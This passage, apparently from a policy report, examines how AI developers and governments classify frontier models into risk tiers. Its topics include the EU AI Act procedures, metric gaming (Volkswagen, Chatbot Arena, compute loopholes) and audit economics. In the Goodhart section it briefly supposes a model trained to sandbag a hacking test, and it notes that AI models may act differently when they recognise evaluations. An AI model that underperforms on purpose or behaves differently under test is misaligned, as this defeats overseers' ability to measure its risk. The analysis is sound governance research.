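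OpenAI is also only partly clear about who made the decision. It writes "we determined" when it gives the capability level, but it is more specific about the safeguards. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the protections were sufficient for release. The judgement about safeguards had the larger practical effect. The Critical class delayed parts of Astra's development for several weeks, but it didn't prevent a release two days after OpenAI assigned the class. An outsider who accepts the class still can't fully check the decision to release, because OpenAI kept the detailed safeguards report private, partly to avoid helping attackers.

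Banks reported lower risks when high estimates cost them money, whereas OpenAI put its own model in its most demanding class. This is some evidence that a developer can classify itself honestly. But the class came from a voluntary policy with no legal duties, and a reputation for having the most capable model may help a company commercially.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's definitions. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon, which would normally take extremely specialised expertise to develop.

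Anthropic's June 2026 *Claude Fable 5* system card also covers the related model Mythos 5, which Anthropic treated as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, it reached the same CB-1 and CB-2 findings for Claude Opus 5.

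The definition of CB-2 had changed not long before. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, compares the versions in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The older wording was about assisting expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The newer wording requires a model to be able to replace the world's leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers seems at least close to the old description but can fall well short of the new one. When a company both writes and applies a definition, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change clarifies the threshold or raises it.

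The evidence on CB-2 comes largely from people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of a later model, found that most of Anthropic's case rested on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic judged the model below the CB-2 threshold because it didn't show good strategic judgement, produce ideas at an expert's level or give technical advice with the right degree of confidence. Those weaknesses are highly relevant, and a multiple-choice test would probably miss them. But outsiders can't repeat the sessions and can only examine Anthropic's account of them. Another group of testers might also have got more dangerous help from the model.

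Anthropic classifies many of its other models by comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model didn't go beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 5 below its threshold for automated AI research because it was weaker than Mythos 5 on every automated test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*.

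Comparing a weaker model with the strongest one takes little work and is a fairly sound way to classify it, provided that the strongest one was classified correctly. If the finding on Mythos 5 was wrong, Anthropic could also be wrong about every model it cleared by comparison with Mythos 5. The method can also wrongly clear a model that is weaker on all the tests but better at something they don't measure.

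### The classified benchmark

The American government also classifies models by judgement, but with much less published evidence. Executive Order 14409 created the class of "covered frontier models" and gave federal agencies 60 days from 2 June 2026 to build a classified benchmark of cyber ability and choose the threshold. The text in the Federal Register requires the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to consult other officials before determining whether a model qualifies. Developers can ask whether a model still in training would qualify. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not see its own result.

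The wording leaves some doubt about whether the Director sets the threshold, classifies each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, and objects that no outsider can catch a mistake. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the review could miss dangerous models if large developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

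The administration finished the framework by the start of August but kept it confidential. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, and no report of its publication had appeared by early December.

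OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted Astra for review and that the process was "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or confirm that a review took place. Outsiders can therefore read OpenAI's detailed reasons for putting Astra in its own highest cyber class, but not how the NSA's benchmark classified the model.

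### The letter about Claude Fable 5

The government had restricted two models by other means before the framework existed. On 12 June, a few days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer.

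Anthropic received the order in an unpublished letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The letter cited national security but gave no specific details. Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a way around the model's protections, and called the order a misunderstanding. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

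Access returned in stages. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners. Fable 5 came back with additional safeguards on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions. The National Law Review notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. The government reportedly relied on its export control powers, which let it tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence.

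Officials made this decision about a named model, with heavy consequences and no published criteria. The added safeguards suggest there was a real weakness to fix, or at least that Anthropic had to offer something to regain access. Outsiders can't tell which, because neither letter is public. They also can't compare Fable 5 with the models the government left alone.

Two weeks later, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted, as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. OpenAI cooperated, but said it didn't think such a process should become the long-term default.

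### What speed and secrecy are good for

The government's defenders can point out that the Commerce Department acted within days of Fable 5's release, whereas amending a law takes months or years. If the flaw had been as serious as officials apparently believed, waiting for comments on a draft rule would have left the model open to attackers. Officials could also reverse the decision quickly, and did so in under three weeks.

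Secrecy also has benefits. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, as may have happened to Astra with ExploitBench. Foreign governments might also learn from a published benchmark which attacks American agencies can detect. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts this reason for classifying the benchmark, although she is otherwise very critical of the order.

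An intelligence agency may also know things that no company does, such as which groups are planning attacks and which critical systems have unrepaired flaws. Congressman Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A model's ability to break into a piece of software is more dangerous if many hospitals use that software, and a panel without clearances might never learn that they do.

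These are good reasons to hide the test questions and the intelligence behind them, but weaker reasons to hide what the class means. The government could state in general terms what a covered frontier model can do, and describe a few hypothetical models on each side of the threshold. OpenAI has published its definition of the Critical level without revealing how to carry out an attack.

### Criteria, appeals and equal treatment

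Without public criteria, developers can't predict their class. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions that create major uncertainty. The Cato Institute (2026) expects AI companies to worry constantly about the next creative use of an old law, and seriously doubts that the export rules cover AI models.

Critics also question whether the framework is voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation on the day of the second Fable letter, calls it a de facto licensing system and takes the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reaches the same conclusion. An article in Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a permit system with no basis in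 law. But a developer deciding whether to submit a model will remember that the Commerce Department used a different power to switch off Fable 5 with a letter.

A developer that disagrees with its class has little recourse under the order, which creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. The developer could still sue on other grounds. In an earlier dispute, in February 2026, the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A court temporarily blocked parts of that action 27 days later. A ruling on Fable 5 that took as long would have come after access had returned.

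That dispute also makes it harder to trust that the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike. It doesn't prove that the Fable 5 order was a punishment, since the models may have differed in risk. But a published threshold would have let outsiders compare the two cases.

Smaller developers have a different complaint. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that have read the framework are the big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Companies that know the criteria can prepare for them, which gives them an advantage over developers that haven't seen the framework.

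The Commerce Department's small centre for testing advanced models might once have provided an outside check. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By August it had stopped publishing its findings. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear that officials will soften its results.

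The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, independently assess the evaluation standards. This wouldn't require publishing the benchmark. The centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The independent review would answer much of Gottheimer's point about clearances, but it would take some extra time. It wouldn't tell developers where the threshold is.

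The companies may soon face more scrutiny of their judgements. On 3 December, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Whether an auditor can challenge a finding like the one on CB-2 will depend on what it is allowed to see.

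Congress could also give the government's reviews a firmer legal basis. According to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the government benchmark is a sturdier basis for a mandatory system than President Biden's order provided. Gottheimer and a Republican colleague introduced a bill on 10 November that would make NSA reviews compulsory and extend them to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. That would protect companies from endless delay, but a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed agency ran out of time.

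## How metrics are gamed

A developer that knows how a supervisor will classify its model can plan for its duties, but it can also game the classification by changing the measured number, or the evidence shown to an expert judge, without changing the risk. In a mild example, banks' risk estimates fell as soon as those estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. Researchers have since found clearer cases in company payrolls, hospitals and car engines. The researchers' methods would also work on AI, though there is much less data so far.

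### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a pattern in past data tends to break down once officials use it "for control purposes". He was writing about British monetary policy, where a stable relationship between interest rates and the money supply broke down when officials tried to use it. Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that even a genuine correlation can depend on the institutions in place when people collected the data. Similarly, training compute may have tracked capability well among developers who had no legal reason to keep it low.

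The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s from his work on evaluating social programmes. The more officials use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, private contractors who earned more when struggling pupils' test scores rose taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Soviet factories judged by the weight of their output made their heaviest products, such as very large nails, and those judged by the number of items made small ones.

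Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Both laws also describe tendencies, so they don't show how quickly a particular metric will fail or whether it will become useless.

### Honest error and manipulation

A metric can mislead a supervisor without anyone trying to cheat. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a metric and its purpose can fail.

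The "regressional" variant comes from luck. Suppose models' scores on a hacking test average 50, and random error accounts for half of the variance in scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model that scores 80 has an expected true ability of only 65, because models with very high scores tend to have been lucky as well as skilled. A supervisor that picks the highest scorers will therefore overestimate their ability on average.

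In the "extremal" variant, someone applies a pattern outside the range where it was observed. A curve that fits models trained with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP may be badly wrong for a model trained with 10^26.

The "causal" variant starts with the regulator's own action. Perhaps careful developers write long safety reports and also build safer models. If a law then requires everyone to write 200 pages, careless developers will write longer reports without making their models safer.

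Only the "adversarial" variant requires someone whose aims differ from the regulator's. For example, a developer could train a model to do badly on the supervisor's hacking test while leaving the skill available to users who know how to elicit it.

These failures need different remedies. Running a test several times reduces the effect of luck, and new data can correct an old curve, but neither stops a developer that wants a false result. The failures can also combine, as when a developer repeats a test until random error produces the score it wants.

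### French companies with 49 employees

Economists often check whether companies respond to a threshold by looking for bunching, the crowding of companies just below it. They estimate how many companies there would be at each size without the threshold, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the numbers at sizes further from it, and compare this with the actual number. A surplus just below the threshold and a shortage just above it suggest that companies are avoiding the rule.

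Many French labour laws apply only to companies with 50 or more employees. Among other duties, these companies must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and establish a profit-sharing plan. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) looked for bunching in the tax records of French companies from 1995 to 2007.

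The number of companies with *n* employees normally follows a power law, falling smoothly in proportion to *n*^(−β). Garicano and colleagues estimate that β is about 1.8 for French manufacturers. That would mean about 4 percent fewer companies with 50 employees than with 49, but the tax records show a sharp drop. Companies were also more likely to stay at exactly 49 employees for two years running (12 percent) than at 47 (4 percent) or 52 (2 percent).

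The size distribution has a bulge below 50 employees, a gap above it, and fewer companies than expected at larger sizes. From this pattern, Garicano and colleagues estimate that the laws cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. In *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, Gourio and Roys fit a different model to the same kind of distortion and describe the burden as a one-off cost of about a year's average salary, plus a small payroll tax.

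However, the companies had reported their own size on the tax forms. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) instead counted employees from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify, and the peak at 49 disappeared. The share of companies declaring too few employees rose from about 50 percent below the threshold to about 70 percent above it. Leaving out one employee was much more common at companies with 50, leaving out two at companies with 51, and so on.

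Companies faced no tax penalty for misreporting their headcount on the tax form, and understating it could help them avoid a works council. The form was often the only public source on a company's size, so a union looking for companies without a council would rely on it. The share of companies with a council jumped from around 25 to 60 percent when the declared headcount passed 49, although the law used a different measure of size.

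Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data. They still saw a drop at 50 in a year-end headcount, though a weaker one, and their cost estimate barely changed because it depends mostly on the shortage of larger companies. The estimate may therefore hold despite the criticism. But the peak is poor evidence that companies stopped hiring, since many of them seem only to have under-reported their staff.

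### American banks near $10 billion and $50 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rules for American banks above certain sizes. A bank that reaches $10 billion in assets comes under a federal consumer regulator and faces a limit on the fees it earns from debit cards. The Act set another threshold at $50 billion for banks that could endanger the financial system. According to ICLE, a law and economics think tank, this threshold later rose to $100 billion and $250 billion.

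*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) uses banks' bunching below these thresholds to estimate what the rules cost them. A bank that holds back its growth gives up some profit, so its willingness to do this shows how much it wants to avoid the rules. In slides from 2021, Alvero and colleagues put the cost at 0.41 percent of annual profits at the $10 billion threshold and a further 0.11 percent at $50 billion, or about $4.16 million a year in total for a bank at the $50 billion threshold. The published study calls the costs substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. A supervisor can therefore use bunching to check companies' complaints about new duties.

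Banks near the thresholds seem to have changed their business as well as their paperwork. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds expanded their assets and lending more slowly.

The Community Reinvestment Act encourages banks to lend in poorer neighbourhoods, and a reform in the 1990s made its requirements heavier for banks with more than $250 million in assets. *Strategically Staying Small* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that banks bunched below that threshold from 1996 to 2004 but not from 1986 to 1993. This comparison is more convincing than a fitted curve alone, because banks that simply liked to stay below a round number would probably have done so before the reform too.

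### A bunching estimate for training compute

A supervisor could look for bunching below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The table groups invented reports for 236 models into ranges, with the top of each range about 26 percent above the bottom. The supervisor fits a straight line through the first three groups and the last two, which are far enough from the threshold to be unaffected, and uses the line to calculate the expected numbers.

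| Reported compute (10^24 FLOP) | Expected models | Reported models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0–5.0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 5.0–6.3 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| 6.3–7.9 | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| 7.9–10 | 31 | 49 | +18 |
| 10–12.6 | 28 | 14 | −14 |
| 12.6–15.8 | 25 | 21 | −4 |
| 15.8–20 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 20–25 | 19 | 19 | 0 |

There are 18 more models than expected just below the threshold and 18 fewer above it, so about 18 models seem to have moved below it. An expected count of 31 typically varies by about √31, or 5.6, so a surplus of 18 is unlikely to be chance. With a tenth as many models, the supervisor would expect about 3 in that group and might see 5, a difference that could easily be chance.

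Real data are still closer to the smaller case. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP as of April 2025. Its median forecast is 165 by the end of 2028, which would be enough for a rough estimate only if the bunching were strong.

Even a clear surplus wouldn't show what the 18 developers had done. Some might have trained their models for less time, which could make the models less capable and perhaps less dangerous. Others might have done the same training but counted less of it, perhaps by using the full 30 percent margin for error that the EU allows.

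*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that all the compute rules it compares rely on figures that developers report themselves. To draw the same chart from independent data, a supervisor would need a source like the French payroll records, and invoices from cloud providers could serve. If the bump disappeared, developers had probably misreported their compute, but if it stayed, they had probably trained less.

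### Performance measured under known conditions

People can game a metric more easily when they know how and when they will be measured. In the early 2000s, the British government set waiting-time targets for English hospitals and published star ratings. Managers of badly rated hospitals risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

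One target limited the time patients spent in emergency departments to four hours. The share who stayed longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to about 5 percent in the spring of 2004. But some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of treating them within four hours. Ambulance services had a target of eight minutes for the most urgent calls, and inspectors found that about a third of them had "corrected" response times to meet it.

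Waiting times probably improved, and Bevan and Hood don't dismiss the targets as a failure. They object that nobody audited the figures well enough to separate real improvement from gaming. Patients in independent surveys reported longer waits than the official statistics showed.

Volkswagen's deception was more deliberate. Regulators tested cars in a laboratory, where each car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Volkswagen's software detected the test from clues such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position, then switched on the full emissions controls. On the road, the diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

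Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and polluted less during it, so a second laboratory could have repeated the test and got the same misleading result. A small team at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable equipment and measuring their emissions on ordinary roads. The work cost less than $100,000, and Volkswagen later paid billions in penalties and compensation. AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so repeating an evaluation may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

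### Choosing the best score on a leaderboard

The best-documented case of gaming in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. Users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. The rankings attract a lot of publicity, so developers have a commercial reason to do well.

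*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that the organisers had let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on a separate ranking for models that process images.

To see how much it helps to submit several versions of a model, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so the difference was probably luck, but a company can keep the higher score. If random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average. The advantage grows when the versions differ. Two versions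 of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Developers can also train on requests from the site's users. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70 percent, the model's success rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits for other tasks. OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 41 fully open-source models had received less than a tenth combined.

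The site's rules allowed the private tests. The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so the study can't show how much Meta gained. Many of them worked at Cohere, a smaller competitor on the same ranking, as they acknowledge in the study. The experiment with identical copies is still persuasive, because its result is what one would expect from random error.

A developer that wants a low risk class could test several versions of a model for dangerous abilities and report only the lowest score. Suppose each version's true score is 55, the low class requires a score below 50, and random error has a standard deviation of 5. One test has a 16 percent chance of putting the model in the low class. If the developer can run five tests and report only the lowest score, the chance is 58 percent.

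Singh and colleagues propose five changes to the ranking:

- publish every score, including those from private tests;
- limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time;
- remove proprietary and open models at equal rates;
- choose models for comparison according to how uncertain their scores are;
- list all the models that the site has removed.

A law could require developers to register each test before running it and then report every result. This would be the most useful change for setting risk classes, and it would cost little.

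### What counts towards a compute threshold

Developers may be able to build more capable models with less compute that counts toward a threshold, without reporting anything false. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four techniques that save training compute and how the EU's rule and President Biden's order treated each. Both were unclear in places. The European Commission has since answered some of the questions about the EU's rule, and Biden's order is no longer in force.

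| Technique | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute |
| Training a new model with help from an existing one | Allow for a saving of up to about tenfold |
| Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again | Allow for a saving of 20 to 76 percent |
| Using much more compute when the model runs | Take that compute into account as well |

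The Commission's guidelines go further than the first repair, because they count fine-tuning from the first operation, but they don't adopt the second. The student model in the earlier distillation example used 5×10^24 FLOP of training compute, and a tenfold correction would raise this to 5×10^25, well above the EU's threshold.

But the corrections are imprecise. If an enlarged model was trained with 8×10^24 FLOP, training it from scratch would have taken 1×10^25 FLOP if enlarging it saved 20 percent of the compute, or 3.3×10^25 if it saved 76 percent. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings. Always using the largest correction would catch more models that evade the threshold, but it would also wrongly flag more developers that were just being efficient.

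Nobody has publicly shown that a developer held a model below a compute threshold to avoid legal duties. Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do, not what any has done. The techniques also save a lot of money, so using them doesn't show that a developer wants to avoid the law. But the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence of good behaviour, because developers report their own figures, there are few models to compare, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

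### What the defences cost

Measures against gaming put costs on different people. Some take up the supervisor's time, while others make honest developers' duties harder to predict.

| Defence | Cost to the supervisor | Cost to honest developers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over time | Very low | Low | Reacts slowly to sudden growth |
| Several metrics at once | Low if the figures already exist | More false alarms | Developers may be able to game all of them |
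| Anti-avoidance clause | Low to write, high to enforce | Uncertainty about unusual plans | Needs proof of purpose |
| Secret or changing tests | High, because tests need replacing | Less predictable classes | Questions leak, and scores are harder to compare |
| Audits | High | Staff time and access to secrets | Can miss a well-hidden falsehood |

Averaging a metric over time is the easiest defence against a brief change timed for the day of measurement, such as the year-end adjustments that some of the largest banks make. Until 2019, French labour duties began only after a company had exceeded 50 employees for at least 12 months in the previous three years, so a company above that threshold couldn't escape them by dismissing someone for a month. AI laws could average revenue, research spending or user numbers. Averaging doesn't help with training compute, which is already a running total.

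Adding metrics makes gaming harder when exceeding any one threshold puts a developer in the high class, because the developer then has to game every metric to stay out. But if a developer is in the high class only when it exceeds every threshold, gaming one metric is enough. California, New York and Illinois reserve their heavier duties for developers above both a compute and a revenue threshold, so a developer can avoid those duties by reducing whichever figure is easier to reduce.

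Tax law often includes anti-avoidance clauses, which let an authority ignore an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax, even if it follows the letter of the rules. A similar clause in an AI law could let the supervisor add together training runs that a developer had split up mainly to stay below a threshold. This would discourage obvious schemes without the legislator having to predict them. But it would be very hard to prove that a developer used distillation mainly to avoid a duty, because distillation also makes models cheaper to run. The clause also requires somebody to judge the developer's purpose, which removes some of the predictability that made the metric attractive.

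The Texarkana contractors prepared for the exact questions on their test. Changing the questions stops developers from doing the same. The supervisor can publish last year's questions so that developers know roughly what to expect. It also needs to test the same models on some old and new questions, so that it can tell whether scores fell because models became less capable or because the test became harder.

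Audits are expensive, but they are the only one of these defences that directly checks whether a reported figure is true. The supervisor can save money by auditing developers at random, provided the penalty is large enough. Suppose a false figure saves a developer *S*, the chance of an audit is *q*, and an audit always finds the falsehood and leads to a fine *F*. Lying is unprofitable if

*q* × *F* > *S*

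If the duties cost $4 million and the supervisor audits one developer in ten, the fine has to exceed $40 million to deter evasion. A start-up might not be able to pay that. If it could pay at most $15 million, the supervisor would have to audit more than a quarter of such companies. The supervisor could spend less by concentrating on developers that report figures just below the threshold, but developers would then have a reason to report somewhat lower figures.

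## Ways of combining metrics and judgement

Developers can game a metric, and experts can be lenient or inconsistent. Because these weaknesses differ, each method can correct some of the other's mistakes. How well this works depends on what the supervisor uses the metric for.

### Four jobs for a number

A number can be a trigger, a default, a minimum or a piece of evidence.

A metric can be used as a trigger to select which models get a review, and the reviewers then decide the class. Heim and Koessler want training compute to be used this way. A metric can also be a default, which puts a model in the high class unless the developer shows that the model doesn't belong there. It can instead set a minimum class, in which case experts may only move the model up. The output floor in bank regulation is also a minimum, though it limits banks' own risk models rather than experts. Finally, a metric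 can be one of several pieces of evidence that officials consider, which may be how the National Security Agency uses its classified benchmark.

The designs also differ in who has the burden of proof, meaning who loses when the evidence is unclear.

| What the number does | Who has the burden of proof | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers a review | Supervisor, during the review | Misses below the threshold, where nobody looks |
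| Sets a default | Developer | False alarms that cost too much to contest, and misses below the threshold |
| Sets a minimum | Supervisor, to move a model up | False alarms that nobody may correct |
| Informs a decision | Supervisor | Either error, depending on the officials |

The earlier invented example can show how much this matters. Of 100 models, 10 were dangerous. The metric missed 3 of them and raised 15 false alarms, while the experts missed 2 and raised 10. Suppose the experts' errors are unrelated to the metric's, and every developer contests its default. Suppose also that when developers have the burden of proof, experts leave nine in ten of the dangerous models they review, and a third of the harmless ones, in the high class.

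| Design | Misses | False alarms | Reviews | Cost of errors if a miss costs 1 | Cost of errors if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric alone | 3 | 15 | 0 | 18 | 75 |
| Trigger | 4.4 | 1.7 | 22 | 6.1 | 89.7 |
| Contestable default | 3.7 | 5 | 22 | 8.7 | 79 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 23.3 | 78 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
| Number informs experts | 2 | 10 | 100 | 12 | 50 |

If a miss causes no more loss than a false alarm, the trigger's errors cause the least total loss. If a miss causes 20 times as much loss, the trigger and the default are both worse than using the metric alone, because the experts sometimes release a dangerous model and never review models below the threshold. The minimum then does best, and it beats the metric alone as long as each review causes less than about half the loss of a false alarm. In practice, the advantage would probably be smaller, because experts who know a model's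 compute are likely to make some of the same mistakes as the metric.

### The default in EU law

The EU's AI Act combines a compute threshold with expert judgement. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which puts the model in the higher risk class, though the developer can contest this. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in that class if it judges that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

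The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the notification procedure. The developer must submit a notification within two weeks that gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25 FLOP, and explains how the developer estimated it. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must keep tracking its compute for as long as it works on the model.

When it notifies the Commission, the developer can argue against the classification on the grounds that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models, or that the model poses no systemic risk despite having such capabilities. The European Commission's guidelines put the burden of proof on the developer, whose evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's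 design, training data and expected use of tools. It also considers how far the model is above the threshold, so the case should be easier to make for a model at 1.1×10^25 FLOP than for one at 10^26.

A developer can't use safeguards, such as blocking dangerous requests, to leave the class and escape its duties, because the Commission considers that the risk is still there and somebody has to keep managing it. This seems right, since a developer that left the class because of its safeguards would no longer have a legal duty to maintain them.

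Before rejecting a developer's arguments, the Commission has to show the developer a draft decision, give it access to the file and let it respond. But Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the strict duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it notifies the developer. It can reverse that decision later if the facts change substantially or the developer gave misleading information.

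This arrangement makes it less risky for the Commission to take its time, because a dangerous model stays under the strict duties during a dispute. The developer of a harmless model pays for the delay. If the duties cost $400,000 a month and a decision takes six months, the developer spends $2.4 million on them even if it wins. A developer that plans to replace its model within a year may not contest the class, and then the false alarm is never corrected.

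### Designating a model below the threshold

For models below the threshold, the burden of proof is on the Commission. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The European Union's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists seven things to consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
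- training compute, or related figures such as cost and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end-users.

A metric can settle one criterion on the list. The Commission presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment", and the annex gives the criteria no weights. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), the Commission's research arm published six reports in October 2025 on subjects including compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and reach.

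Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes uncertainty about systemic risk part of the law, as a flexible and uncertain legal category, instead of resolving it. This criticism fits designation better than the compute presumption, because a developer can calculate whether its model's training compute is above 10^25 FLOP but not whether the model's impact is "equivalent" to that of the most advanced models.

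The scientific panel is meant to help the Commission notice models that its own staff might overlook. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the higher class. The alert must give facts and reasons. It doesn't change the model's class, but the Commission can respond by demanding information or testing the model.

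The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members to support an alert. The panel has 60 members, so 31 have to agree. That protects developers from an alert based on a few people's hunch, but it could also slow down a warning that only a handful of specialists can assess. If the panel had ten experts on hacking, for example, they would need to convince at least 21 colleagues from other fields.

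Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, criticised how the EU planned to choose the panel's experts. Each member state was to have at least one, and 80 percent of the seats, or 48, were to go to people from the EU and four neighbouring countries. He wanted the Commission to look for the strongest specialists instead, especially independent testers. He wrote before the Commission appointed the panel in June 2026, so his article identifies a risk in the selection rules but does not assess the members.

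A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. It has to give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the model in the class, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again.

### Models A and B under the EU's rules

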